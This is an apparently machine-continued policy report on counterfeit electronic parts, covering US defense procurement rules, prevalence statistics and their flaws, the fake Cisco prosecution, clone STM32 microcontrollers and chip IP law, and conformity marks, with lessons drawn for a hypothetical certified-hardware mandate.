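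Under the sourcing clause, a contractor that cannot confirm that a part is new and that no supplier has mixed it with used or returned stock must promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing. It must also inspect, test and authenticate the part. The National Law Review described this as turning "let the buyer beware" on its head. The clause depends on the contractor admitting that its paperwork is incomplete, so an honest contractor with forged paperwork that looks complete would have no reason to notify anyone.

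Congress softened the cost rule almost immediately. The next year, according to the legislative history reproduced on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, the House proposed letting contractors with approved systems recover their costs if they had bought from a trusted supplier or if the government had provided the part. The Senate accepted only the exception for government-provided parts. Congress later added another, for parts that contractors buy in line with the sourcing rules. The argument for this exception is that a company that followed the rules and still received a fake has done what the law requires. The argument against it is that a contractor that has to pay for every fake has a reason to go beyond the rules, for example by testing more samples than the standard requires.

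As of December 2025, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Contract clauses* required contracting officers to leave the detection-system clause out of contracts set aside for small businesses. Training, test equipment and audits cost small companies proportionately more, and Congress wants those companies to win defense contracts. But small resellers were among the intermediaries that worried McCain.

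### What changed afterwards

There is no good measure of whether section 818 reduced the number of counterfeits. The committee had concluded that the Pentagon did not know how many counterfeits it had, so later investigators had no baseline.

In 2016, GAO counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from contractors. That is about 105 a year, compared with about 135 a year in the two years whose reporting the committee had called woefully inadequate. The auditors concluded that the department needed to improve both its reporting and its oversight, though fewer reports could also mean fewer counterfeits, and part of the period fell before the 2014 rule.

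More recent figures come from ERAI, a private organization that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. According to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025), the number of suspect and substandard parts reported to ERAI rose again in 2024. About half of the reports came from organizations outside the United States, which the defense rules mostly do not cover, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of section 818.

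ERAI also found that parts still available through authorized channels were not significantly less likely to be suspect than others. Obsolescence, which Levin and the contractors had blamed for much of the problem, explains fakes in old weapons but not fakes of chips that buyers could order from the manufacturer's own dealers. Some buyers must be going to the open market for other reasons, presumably price or delivery time. The sourcing rule is most useful for these parts, because a defense contractor that obeys it will not buy them on the open market.

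The issue has come up repeatedly in the Senate. In a letter to the Pentagon about Chinese counterfeit parts, Senator Charles Grassley cited earlier letters he had sent to two defense secretaries, Mark Esper in August 2019 and later Lloyd Austin.

The Department of Defense has been replacing parts of its procurement regulations, including the counterfeit rules, through *class deviations*, directives that take effect before the formal text changes. The changes follow executive orders on simplifying federal procurement, which *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* (2026) records that the department published 31 revised parts on December 18, 2025 and more in January. The department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* replaces the quality-assurance part, which contains the counterfeit rules, and remains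 in force until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Section 818 is an act of Congress, so the department can shorten or reword the rules that implement it but cannot cancel the duties it imposes.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power stations have the same trouble with old equipment, since many run for decades on designs whose original suppliers have left the business. In February 2022, the independent inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a special inquiry into counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items, including mechanical parts as well as electronics. The inspector general found such items in operating plants but could not say how many there were, because the NRC generally did not require operators to track or report them, except mainly in serious cases such as the failure of equipment with a significant safety function. For comparison,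 the inquiry noted that Department of Energy staff had identified more than 100 incidents in fiscal year 2021 alone, five of which involved safety-significant components.

The NRC's approach may suit a regulator with limited staff that wants to hear about failures that matter for safety and leave the rest to each operator's own quality program. But it would be useless for enforcing a proof check, because a device can skip the check without ever failing.

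### The fake Cisco business

Onur Aksoy ran a much larger operation than any of the brokers in the Senate's three chains, and he sold whole machines rather than parts. According to the Department of Justice, which prosecuted him, he controlled at least 19 companies in New Jersey and Florida, along with about 15 storefronts on Amazon and at least 10 on eBay. Through them he sold tens of thousands of network devices from China and Hong Kong as new Cisco equipment. Cisco makes the switches and routers that connect computers within and between organizations. The business took in more than $100 million, and its customers included hospitals, schools, government agencies and the military.

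Many of the devices started out as genuine but older or cheaper Cisco models, some of which previous owners had sold or discarded. Workshops in China altered them to look like newer and more expensive models, and added pirated software, false labels and Cisco boxes. The trade in refurbished chips worked the same way, but with single components instead of whole switches.

Between 2014 and 2022, customs officers seized about 180 shipments of counterfeit Cisco devices bound for his companies. Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that he stop, and he answered at least two of them by having his lawyer supply forged documents. In July 2021, federal agents searched his warehouse and took 1,156 counterfeit devices. He pleaded guilty in June 2023, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay Cisco $100 million.

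Unlike the sellers in the Senate's cases, his suppliers also had to get around software checks. Cisco's software checked that the customer had a valid license and that the hardware was authentic, and prosecutors said that the workshops added components to the devices specifically to bypass those checks. The checks were roughly equivalent to a proof check, and the people who wanted to defeat them could open the devices and modify the hardware.

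## Estimating how many components are counterfeit

The Senate committee's 1,800 cases and the 180 seized shipments of fake Cisco equipment are counts of detected cases. Calculating a rate also requires the number of parts bought or examined, which hardly anyone recorded. Fifty suspect chips would be far more alarming if a contractor had inspected 200 than if it had inspected a million. The counts are also unreliable because they depend on how hard people looked. A company that tests none of its parts has the same record as one with no counterfeits in its stock.

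### The Commerce Department's survey

The US Department of Commerce made the most ambitious count. In June 2007 the Naval Air Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's aircraft, suspected that more and more counterfeits were reaching its weapons and asked the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to collect data in place of anecdotes. The bureau could legally compel companies to answer, and 387 organizations did: 83 chip and component makers, 98 distributors, 32 circuit board assemblers, 121 defense contractors and 53 military organizations.

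The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) reports that 39% of respondents encountered a counterfeit at least once between 2005 and 2008. Incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008.

Neither figure measures the rate of counterfeiting. The 39% is a share of organizations, so a company that found one fake in four years counts as much as one that found thousands. An incident could involve one part or a thousand, and the Bureau of Industry and Security included suspected as well as confirmed counterfeits. Its survey form stated a more modest goal, to "quantify reported identification of counterfeits".

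The rise in reported incidents is also weaker evidence of growth in counterfeiting than it looks. Component makers reported an estimated 8,644 of the 9,356 incidents in 2008, or 92%, and only 42 of the 83 makers had encountered any counterfeits. The other four groups' combined total rose from about 500 in 2005 to about 700 in 2008. The makers' total more than doubled from 3,369 in 2005 to 7,295 in 2006, then barely changed in 2007. A few companies starting to keep records could have caused that jump. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed better detection and better tracking as possible explanations, alongside real growth in counterfeits.

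Some incidents may also appear twice. If a contractor found a suspect chip and asked the maker to check it, both could have reported it.

The military's answers show that a low count means little when few organizations look for counterfeits. Only 14 of the 53 military organizations had encountered counterfeits, and only one of those 14 had filed an incident report. In the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies most of the military's spare parts, 26% of the organizations did any testing before they put parts into stock, compared with 32% elsewhere in the department. Much of this testing only checked that the part number matched the paperwork. One organization in the agency said it would identify a counterfeit only if it noticed "an unexplained rise in failures".

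In 87% of the Defense Logistics Agency's organizations, staff kept identical parts from different suppliers in the same bin, without separate documents. Anyone who later found a fake in the bin could not tell which supplier had sent it, let alone what share of that supplier's parts were fake.

### Reports and seizures

The GIDEP database received 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, or about 135 a year. Contractors and laboratories selected by the Senate disclosed about 900 cases a year over the same period. The Commerce survey counted 9,356 incidents in 2008. These figures differ by a factor of up to 70, but all of them could be accurate because each source counted a different thing and drew on a different group of organizations.

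The SIA, the chip makers' association, blurred this distinction in its written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It cited the Commerce figures as incidents "discovered by the military and military suppliers". Most of the reports came from component makers, which supply the military but also sell to civilian customers.

Changes in the reporting rules make it hard to compare GIDEP's counts over time. According to ERAI's history of the legislation, a federal rule has required contractors and subcontractors to report certain suspect parts to GIDEP since December 23, 2019. Any increase after that date may reflect the rule rather than growth in the counterfeit trade. ERAI's own yearly counts of suspect and substandard parts depend on who chooses to report. Those counts rose in 2024, but from the counts alone, the rise could be due to more fakes, more reporters or better laboratories.

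Customs seizures depend on what port officers can recognize, so they are less objective than they look. Until August 2008, an officer who suspected a chip was counterfeit could send a photograph of its surface to the manufacturer named on it, which looked up the printed codes in its confidential database. According to the SIA, this quickly settled almost 85% of requests. Customs officers then began to black out everything in the photographs except the trademark, because officials feared that officers could be liable for disclosing confidential information.

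The SIA told the Senate Armed Services Committee that seizures of counterfeit chips had risen year after year before the change and fallen since. It said that over the same period, its members received more complaints from customers whose counterfeit chips had failed. The SIA was lobbying to reverse the policy, so it had a reason to describe events this way. But the policy could plausibly have reduced seizures without reducing counterfeiting, and someone who saw only seizure totals would have concluded that the trade was shrinking.

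The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes estimates of world trade in counterfeit goods of all kinds, which also start from customs seizures. Statisticians can adjust for differences between countries and products, but not for fakes that customs officers in every port failed to recognize. Seizures also concern forged trademarks, so a chip sold openly under its own name would not appear in the data, whether or not it performed a proof check.

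### The $7.5 billion loss

Two figures recur in discussions of counterfeit chips. One is that counterfeiting costs American chip companies more than $7.5 billion a year and nearly 11,000 jobs. Senator Levin quoted it when he opened the November 2011 hearing, and Brian Toohey, the SIA's president, repeated it as the association's own estimate but did not explain in his spoken testimony how the association had arrived at it.

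The Senate Armed Services Committee included the figure in the press release for its 2012 report and attributed it to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). ERAI described it as a cost to "the semiconductor industry", without limiting it to American companies. The SIA's *Detecting and Removing Counterfeit Semiconductors in the U.S. Supply Chain* (2018) cites Toohey's 2011 testimony for the figure. All these mentions therefore rest on one estimate by a trade association whose members would benefit from stricter enforcement.

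The estimate of "nearly 11,000" lost jobs probably does not come from separate evidence. The SIA may have assumed that jobs fall in proportion to revenue. According to its testimony, American chip companies had sales of over $140 billion in 2010 and employed nearly 200,000 people in the United States. A loss of $7.5 billion is about 5.4% of those sales, and the same share of 200,000 workers is about 10,700.

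Estimating lost revenue properly would require knowing how many fakes were sold, what the genuine parts cost, and how many buyers would otherwise have bought from the manufacturer. Nobody knows the first number, and the third would often be small. A manufacturer that stopped making a chip ten years ago loses no sales when someone buys a fake of it, and many of the chips in the Senate's cases were obsolete. Buyers who knowingly choose refurbished parts because they are 70% cheaper might not pay full price either.

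The SIA noted that the counterfeit dealer VisionTech took in nearly $16 million between 2007 and 2009. At that pace, it would take about 1,400 such companies to reach the estimated $7.5 billion a year. Genuine parts cost more than fakes, so fewer companies could cause the same loss in sales.

### The 15 percent of Pentagon spare parts

The other figure is that up to 15% of the Pentagon's spare parts are counterfeit. In his written testimony, Toohey attributed this to "some experts" and cited the BusinessWeek article from which McCain had read out the Shantou dealer's admissions. That article, *Dangerous Fakes* (Grow, Tschang et al., 2008), attributed the estimate to one person, Robert Ernst. He led research into counterfeit parts for the aging-aircraft program of the Naval Air Systems Command, which had also asked for the Commerce survey. Ernst estimated that "as many as 15%" of the spare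 and replacement microchips the Pentagon bought were counterfeit.

The claim changed as people repeated it. Gizmodo's *Fake Electronic Components Cause Military Malfunctions* dropped "as many as", which turned an upper limit into a flat 15%. It also said that several military aircraft crashes could be attributed to fake chips, although Ernst had told BusinessWeek that it was very hard to determine whether fakes had contributed to particular crashes. In 2011, Toohey told senators that "experts" had made the estimate, and in his spoken testimony he replaced "microchips" with "parts", a much larger category.

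Ernst knew the subject well, and the military had assigned him to study it. But someone in his position tends to see chips that have failed or aroused suspicion, which are more likely to be fake than purchases overall. Nobody could have checked his figure against the Pentagon's records, either. GAO's *Defense Supplier Base* (2010) found that the department was limited in its ability to determine the extent of counterfeits in its supply chain. The 15% is therefore best read as an informed guess at an upper limit for spare microchips in 2008.

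### What a sample of 18 can show

A buyer who cannot test every chip can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of a large lot is fake, and the buyer tests *n* randomly chosen chips without error. Each chip is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are genuine, and the buyer misses the problem, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the case the Senate committee traced, the sample had 18 chips. If 5% of the lot is fake, the chance that the sample contains no fakes is 0.95^18, or about 40%. If 10% is fake, the chance is about 15%. Larger samples are much more likely to include a fake.

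| Share of the lot that is fake | Chance that 18 random chips all pass | Chance that 59 all pass | Chance that 299 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

After a clean sample, the buyer can use the same formula to estimate how large the share of fakes could still be. The usual estimate is the *95% upper bound*, the share at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. For 18 chips, this means solving (1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 15%. A lot of 10,000 chips could therefore contain 1,500 fakes and still have about a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 18. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, which is 17% for 18 chips and 1% for 300.

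These figures assume that the test catches every fake. If it catches only half, testing a random sample of 18 from a lot that is 10% fake finds no fakes 40% of the time, as a perfect test would with a lot that is 5% fake. The upper bound doubles to about 31%. A weak test is a realistic worry, since the laboratory that tested GAO's purchases found that X-ray images alone exposed only three of 12 suspect orders.

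The figures also assume that the buyer draws each chip independently from the whole lot. Fakes often arrive together, for example on one reel out of ten. A buyer who takes all 18 chips from one reel learns almost nothing about the other nine reels.

### When the seller picks the sample

None of this arithmetic applies if the seller chooses which chips are tested, as happened with L-3's memory chips. A seller with 18 genuine chips can send those for testing, and they will pass whether the rest of the lot is 1% fake or entirely fake.

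Suppose a buyer thinks, before testing, that a lot is equally likely to be clean or to contain 10% fakes. If a random sample of 18 chips passes, her confidence that the lot is clean should rise from 50% to 87%, because a clean lot always passes and a lot with 10% fakes passes only 15% of the time. If a dishonest seller picked the sample, he could include only genuine chips, so either lot would pass every time and her confidence should stay at 50%. A more accurate laboratory would not help her, because the problem is how the sample was chosen.

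A buyer's choice of orders can also bias the estimate. All 16 of GAO's undercover orders produced suspect parts or parts that should not exist, but the orders were not a representative sample of what those websites sold. Nine were for chips that could not be genuine, because the part number was invalid or the date was later than the end of production, so only dishonest or careless dealers could fill them. The other seven were for rare or obsolete parts, from vendors among the cheapest that replied.

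### How to get a usable rate

A usable estimate would begin with a defined population, such as all the memory chips that American defense contractors buy in a year, grouped by where they buy them. Investigators posing as ordinary customers would then buy a random sample of these chips, in proportion to sales. They would choose which chips to test from each lot themselves and send them to a laboratory that did not know the seller.

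The laboratory would have to open at least some chip packages, because external tests miss many fakes. It would also need the manufacturers' help, because only they can interpret many of the codes. Thomas Sharpe, whose laboratory tested GAO's parts, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that manufacturers only sometimes cooperated with such requests. If they helped mainly with their current products, the estimate would be poor for obsolete ones.

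The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of purchases than on the number of chips. To measure a rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, investigators would need about 460 independent purchases. Even separate purchases may not be independent. GAO found that two of its vendors used different company names but gave identical payment details, so they may have been the same people selling the same stock.

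According to ERAI, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 required the Pentagon to study whether and how widely counterfeit parts had already reached weapons in service. The act for fiscal year 2019 authorized a pilot program to test whether cameras and image-recognition software could judge the authenticity of chips in weapon systems. A reliable camera test would make much larger samples affordable, since inspectors could return the genuine chips to use.

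### What a mandate would have to measure

The regulator behind a certified-hardware mandate would want to know its *leakage*, the share of devices in use that do not perform the proof check. Even an accurate counterfeit rate would not measure this, because it would include used secure chips that dealers sell as new, which may still check every command, and omit hobby controllers that shops sell honestly, which perform no check.

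The test would be easier than the tests for counterfeits. An inspector could try an invalid command on every sampled device and open only a few to look for tampering.

Choosing the devices would be harder. Random purchases in shops would show how many uncertified devices were reaching the market, but they would miss devices that owners altered later and old ones made before the mandate. A register of certified drones would list only drones that their owners had registered, and a count of failed attestations would include only devices that had tried to use a service. Reports from the public would be worse than the GIDEP figures, because owners who chose a drone without the check would not report it.

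The regulator would need a way to observe devices without their owners' cooperation. For drones, it could place radar at randomly chosen sites and times and compare the flights detected with the permits issued. If radar detected 2,000 flights and only 1,900 matched a valid permit, 5% would be unexplained. Inspectors would then have to find some of those drones, because a flight might also lack a matching permit due to a lost radio signal or a mistake in the records. This comparison works only where uncertified devices are visible, and GPUs running in private buildings are much harder to count.

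The sample size needed would also depend on how much leakage was acceptable. If a random sample of about 3,000 devices included none without the check, the 95% upper bound would be 0.1%. In a fleet of a million drones, that would still allow up to 1,000 without it. If the mandate were meant to prevent a disaster that a single machine could cause, the regulator would have to search where it most expected to find such machines. Targeted searches are the best way to find noncompliant machines, but their results can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

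## Clone microcontrollers and legal substitutes

Many of the chips on hobby drone controllers imitate another company's product, and the imitation is often legal. The main chip is usually a *microcontroller*, a small computer on a single piece of silicon. It combines a processor, a memory that holds its program (the *firmware*), and *peripherals*, which are circuits that time signals, measure voltages or exchange data with other chips. Robots, medical devices, aircraft and cars use microcontrollers, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers*.

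### What "pin-compatible" means

A microcontroller comes in a package with metal legs, or *pins*, which the factory solders to a circuit board. Two microcontrollers are *pin-compatible* if they come in the same package and each pin has the same electrical role, so an engineer can solder either one to the same board. For example, both chips receive power through the same pins, and if a pin on one can send pulses to the first motor, the matching pin on the other can too.

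The same firmware will run on both chips only if they also share an *instruction set*, the basic operations a processor can carry out, and the same *registers*, which are small stores at fixed addresses whose bits control the hardware. For example, to change a motor's speed, the firmware writes a number to a timer's register, and the timer sends pulses of that length. If the second chip has a timer register at the same address and treats the number the same way, the motor turns at the same speed. If the register is at a different address, the firmware writes the number to the wrong place.

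Chip makers use "pin-compatible" loosely. In *Migration from GD32E103/C103 series to GD32F30x series* (2024), the Chinese chip company GigaDevice describes two of its product families as "pin to pin compatible under the same package". It also lists some pins that differ slightly because one model has no circuit for CAN, a type of network common in cars. Calling a chip a *drop-in replacement* is a stronger claim, because it means that neither the board nor the firmware has to change.

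### The STM32 and its look-alikes

Several companies imitate the STM32F103, a microcontroller made by the European company STMicroelectronics. Hobbyists know the chip from the "Blue Pill", a circuit board that costs a few dollars.

GigaDevice sells its version of the STM32F103, the GD32F103, under its own name and with its own manuals. Both chips use the Cortex-M3, a processor design that the British company Arm licenses to chip makers. Arm Keil's *GD32F103* page lists the GigaDevice parts. Geehy, another Chinese company, sells the APM32F103, China Key System (CKS) sells the CKS32F103, and WCH sells the CH32F103. Mecrisp-Stellaris Folkdoc's *STM32 CLONES* also lists versions from MindMotion and Hangshun.

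Sellers openly market these chips as replacements. The distributor JLink Technology offers the GD32F103 as a second source that needs only minor firmware changes in most cases, and warns customers that it is "not the same silicon". The security researchers Obermaier, Schink and Moczek (2020) report in *One Exploit to Rule them All?*, their study of such replacements, that a GigaDevice representative at a trade fair in Germany asked them whether they used any STM32 products that his company could replace.

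The same researchers ordered a batch of unusually cheap chips with ST's part number on them. A programming tool flagged the chips' identification code as wrong. When the researchers tilted one under a strong light, they could see a faint CKS marking beneath the ST one. So in 2020 the CKS chip was on sale both as a functional substitute and, re-marked, as a counterfeit part.

The electronics site Hackaday describes fake STM32 chips that cannot run even a program that blinks a light, and suggests that they may be defective ST chips. Its reporter also bought Blue Pill boards from a large German importer whose listing promised an STM32. The boards arrived with WCH chips, correctly marked as CH32F103. The seller admitted knowing this and said boards with genuine ST chips would be back in two months. Only the listing was false, so an inspector who examined the chip alone would have found nothing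 wrong.

### What the law protects

Four kinds of legal protection can apply to a chip.

| Protection | What it covers | What a rival may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark | The name and logo that tell buyers who made the chip | Sell a chip with the same function under another name |
| Copyright | The code stored in the chip | Write different code that has the same effect |
| Chip-layout right | The pattern of circuits on the silicon, which American law calls a *mask work* | Study the pattern and draw an original one |
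| Patent | A particular invention, even if the rival reached it independently | Buy a license, design around the invention, or wait until the patent expires |

Congress created the chip-layout right in 1984. Under section 905 of the US Code's title on copyright, only the owner may reproduce a layout, or import or distribute chips that contain it. But section 906, *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2021), lets anyone, including a competitor, copy a layout to teach, analyze or evaluate it, and then use what they learned in an original layout.

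A dispute over Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors clarified the limits of copyright. The Japanese company NEC sold two chips, the V20 and V30, that had the same pins and ran the same instructions as Intel's. Each instruction in these processors sets off a series of smaller steps, and the code for those steps is called *microcode*. NEC had reverse-engineered Intel's chips, but its own had a different internal design and so had different microcode, according to Hackaday's *Intel V. NEC* (2023). Intel accused NEC of copying, and NEC asked a court to settle the matter because the threat of an injunction was hurting its sales.

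In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Judge William Gray ruled in February 1989, four and a half years into the dispute, that copyright can protect microcode because it is a series of instructions like any other program (Gray, 1989). But he found that NEC's microcode did not infringe Intel's. According to Smarter MSP, he was persuaded partly by microcode written in a *clean room*, by people with no access to the original. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reports that Intel still claimed a broader victory because the court had confirmed that copyright covers the code in chips.

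Tech Monitor took the ruling to mean that making functionally equivalent processors is not illegal. That is a fair reading on copyright, but the decision came from one trial court, and NEC also argued that a patent agreement with Intel allowed what it did. The case is therefore less reassuring for a company without a patent license. Patents are the main legal risk for the maker of a substitute, because independent work is no defense against them. However, they generally expire 20 years after the application, and some old chips stay in demand longer.

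Some substitutes may still infringe copyright. Obermaier and his colleagues compared the chips' *bootloaders*, the small built-in programs that load new firmware. Those in the Geehy and CKS chips were more than 97% identical to ST's, and the researchers concluded that they were copies. If the two companies had no permission, ST might have a copyright claim. But winning it would probably not remove the chips from the market, because the two companies could write their own bootloaders, as GigaDevice did.

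Engineers who use a substitute may also break a contract. In the comments under CNX Software's *Geehy APM32F103 clone of STM32F103 MCU has been tested to work* (2022), one reader claimed that ST's license forbids loading its drivers onto another maker's chip. A second reader pointed out that ST publishes its basic drivers under an open-source license without that restriction. The first conceded this, but quoted terms from ST's website that make it a material breach to use its licensed software with another maker's processor. Any dispute would be between ST and the engineer's company over the use of the software.

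### Why a mandate would have to regulate function

All four protections restrict copying. A clone that omits the proof check copies less of the certified chip than one that includes it, so it is less likely to infringe. If the check were patented, for instance, a rival could avoid the patent by leaving it out. Neither the penalties in section 818 nor a ban on counterfeits would apply to this clone if its maker sold it under its own name.

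Private companies would also have little reason to help enforce the mandate. ST has a motive to find people who forge its logo, because they take its sales, and it can sue them. The maker of a certified drone controller would lose sales to hobby boards sold under their own brands, but it could not sue the sellers unless a law required every such board to contain the check.

That law would need to define the equipment by what it does. Defining it by chip would cover far too much, because the same microcontrollers are used in unrelated products. Anycubic Vyper Doc's *GD32F103 MCU* describes a 3D printer that uses GigaDevice's chip, and a printer also has motors to control. A rule for every chip that can control a motor would apply to printers and washing machines as well as drones.

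A rule for finished drones, like the one in India's draft bill, is easier to apply, but a shop could still sell a general-purpose board for the owner to load with flight software at home. Officials would then have to find individual owners rather than a few importers. A rule for boards advertised as flight controllers would fall in between, but a seller could escape it by changing the description.

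### Same function, different protection

Obermaier and his colleagues examined six chips from four makers: the STM32F103, the Geehy and CKS versions of it, and three GigaDevice models, one of which had no direct ST counterpart. They wanted to know whether the replacements contained ST's silicon design and whether they protected firmware as well as the original did.

The researchers first checked the processor cores. ST's chip contained an early revision of the Cortex-M3, while the Geehy, CKS and two of the GigaDevice chips reported a later one. To rule out a false report, the researchers tested for a known fault in the early revision, and the four replacements did not have it. The sixth chip used a different type of processor, with the open RISC-V instruction set. The researchers then dissolved the packages in acid and photographed the silicon. It differed in size and layout from chip to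 chip, and GigaDevice had put the processor and the main memory on separate pieces of silicon inside one package. The researchers concluded that each chip was developed independently and that the makers had probably not used stolen design data.

Microcontrollers have a setting meant to stop outsiders from reading the firmware, which manufacturers rely on to keep competitors from copying their products. The researchers found ways to read all of the firmware on every one of the six chips with cheap equipment, though no single method worked on all six. The replacements lacked some of the weaknesses of ST's chip but had others of their own, and one GigaDevice model with an extra level of protection also failed to protect its firmware. The researchers told all four companies more than 90 days before publishing and warned that a proper repair would require new hardware.

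The 2020 tests show that a laboratory's approval of one chip reveals little about the security of another with the same pins and commands. They give no reason to prefer the original, since ST's chip failed too. The tested chips were cheap, general-purpose ones, so a purpose-built security chip might not fail in the same way.

If the proof check were ordinary firmware on such a chip, an attacker who could read the firmware might remove the check and load the rest onto a blank chip, either a genuine ST part or a substitute.

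### What a substitute can and cannot copy

The pins are easy to copy because the original chip's maker publishes their roles so that customers can design boards. It also publishes the registers and commands. A rival can license the same processor core, and then has to build peripherals that respond to the same commands.

Timing is harder to reproduce. The GD32F103 can run at 108 MHz, while ST's STM32F103 is limited to 72 MHz. According to Hackaday, the GD32F103 starts up slightly later because it first copies the firmware from separate memory into faster working memory, and it uses more power when asleep. BlaatSchaap, a hobbyist's site, notes that it needs at least 2.6 volts, against 2.0 for ST's chip, so a battery-powered device might stop working sooner with GigaDevice's chip as the battery runs down. An inspector could use these differences to tell the chips apart, but they are publicly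 known, and a more careful imitator could reduce them.

Fixed identification codes are also easy to copy, because anyone can read the code from one genuine chip and build it into an imitation. The code that exposed the re-marked CKS chips begins with a 2 where the STM32F103's begins with a 1, probably because of the newer processor core. Imitators have little need to copy the genuine code, though, because a user who sees the warning can change one setting in the programming tool and continue, as Hackaday's reporter did.

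A good substitute could even perform the proof check. To verify a signed permit, the drone needs only the checking program and the aviation authority's public key, neither of which is secret. If the check is part of the firmware and the substitute runs the same firmware, it will refuse an unsigned flight plan just as the original would. It would then not be a look-alike device, even though nobody had approved it. If the check is a separate circuit inside the certified chip, the imitator has to build that circuit too, and may see no reason to.

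The device key is the exception. A chip can use its key to answer a fresh challenge without revealing it, so an imitator who records every signal on the pins still cannot produce the next answer. An imitator can copy the key only by getting it from the chip or from whoever installed it, so weak firmware protection matters if the key is stored alongside the firmware. The key would not stop the hobby board from flying, though, because the motors' speed controllers don't require it.

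### Substitution during shortages

Most companies that switch to a substitute do so because they cannot get the original. According to CNX Software, customers were waiting more than a year for most of ST's STM32 microcontrollers by July 2022, during the global chip shortage that began in 2020. Veeral Purohit, who worked for the Indian distributor Sunrom, reported that production of many of its products had stopped. He replaced ST's chip with Geehy's and said that the circuit board, compiled firmware, testing and production all stayed the same. Sunrom also sold the Geehy chip, so he had an interest in recommending it.

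Other engineers had mixed results. One told CNX Software that he had bought six GigaDevice samples, managed to load firmware onto only one, and could not get that one to start. Olimex, a circuit board maker, tried a similar GigaDevice chip in 2015 and found that it worked immediately. A reader pointed out that such a chip has hundreds of registers with many options each, which makes it nearly impossible for one person to test a substitute fully. Under a mandate, a drone company in Sunrom's position would have a working product, a stopped production line and a substitute chip that passed all the company's tests. The company might not think to test whether the new chip still rejected invalid permits.

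The memory shortage of 2026 has led much larger companies to do the same. AI data centers are expected to take 70% of the year's memory chip production, according to Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026). HP, Asus and Acer have begun to buy RAM from the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) for a few budget laptops sold outside the United States, according to Wang (2026), in *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory*. CXMT had 9.5% of world revenue for this type of memory in the second quarter, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

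Memory is easier to substitute than a microcontroller because its pins, timing and commands follow an industry standard rather than one company's manual. Approving a new supplier still takes months of tests on signals, heat and the complete machine, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. CXMT's chips cost no less than Samsung's, so the PC makers gain a second source of supply but not a lower price. They are cautious mainly because they fear offending Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which control more than 90% of the market. "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," an executive at one PC company told *Nikkei Asia*, which TechRadar cites.

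These laptops contain no counterfeit parts, since HP, Asus and Acer know who made the memory and tested it before they used it. American politicians object to where the memory comes from. The US government has designated CXMT as linked to the Chinese military, and in July 2026 a group of lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory chips and press allies to do the same (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*).

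*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers what American companies should do. According to Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ*, the center recommends regulating Chinese memory according to its use. It would remain banned from government, defense and critical infrastructure and face strict controls in cars, medical equipment and connected devices. The U.S. government would consider limited use only in consumer electronics for markets outside the United States.

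A rule based on origin is easier to apply than one based on function, because an official can often identify a chip's maker from its markings and the supplier's records, without testing it. But a factory in any country can make controller boards that lack a proof check, so a mandate based on origin would allow noncompliant boards from approved countries and exclude compliant ones from elsewhere.

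## Fake compliance marks and online marketplaces

If a law bans drone controllers that lack a proof check, shopkeepers and customs officers need a quick way to recognize the legal ones. They can't test every board, so they look for a *conformity mark*, a symbol meaning that a product meets a standard. Three common marks, CE, FCC and UL, involve very different amounts of checking.

### Who checks the product

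Most electronic goods sold in the European Union carry the letters CE. For a product like a phone charger, the manufacturer arranges the tests, keeps a file of the results, signs a declaration that the product meets EU law and prints the letters itself. No official sees the file before the charger goes on sale, though national inspectors can demand it later. The EU requires assessment by an outside body only for riskier goods, such as many medical devices. There is no general public register of CE-marked products, so a buyer who doubts a charger's mark has nowhere to look it up.

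In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio interference. Before a company can sell a device with a radio transmitter, such as a phone or most drones, an FCC-recognized laboratory must test a sample. A private certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues an FCC ID, which combines a company code with a product code. Anyone can look up the ID in a public database and usually find the test report and photographs of the device. The tests cover radio emissions, so a device with a genuine FCC ID may still be electrically unsafe.

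UL, an American safety-testing company, tests products for shock and fire hazards. It also sends inspectors to the factory several times a year to check that the product still matches the sample it approved. UL's mark is a trademark, so the company can sue forgers, just as the chipmaker STMicroelectronics can sue anyone who prints its logo on another company's chip.

| Mark | Who checks before sale | How a buyer can verify it | How a seller can cheat |
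|---|---|---|---|
| CE on a charger | The manufacturer | Usually not at all | Print the letters without testing, or show another model's test report |
| FCC ID | A recognized laboratory and a certification body | Look up the ID and compare the photographs | Copy another product's ID, or use a careless or dishonest laboratory |
| UL | UL, which also inspects the factory | Look up the identifier in UL's database | Copy the mark, or change the design between inspections |

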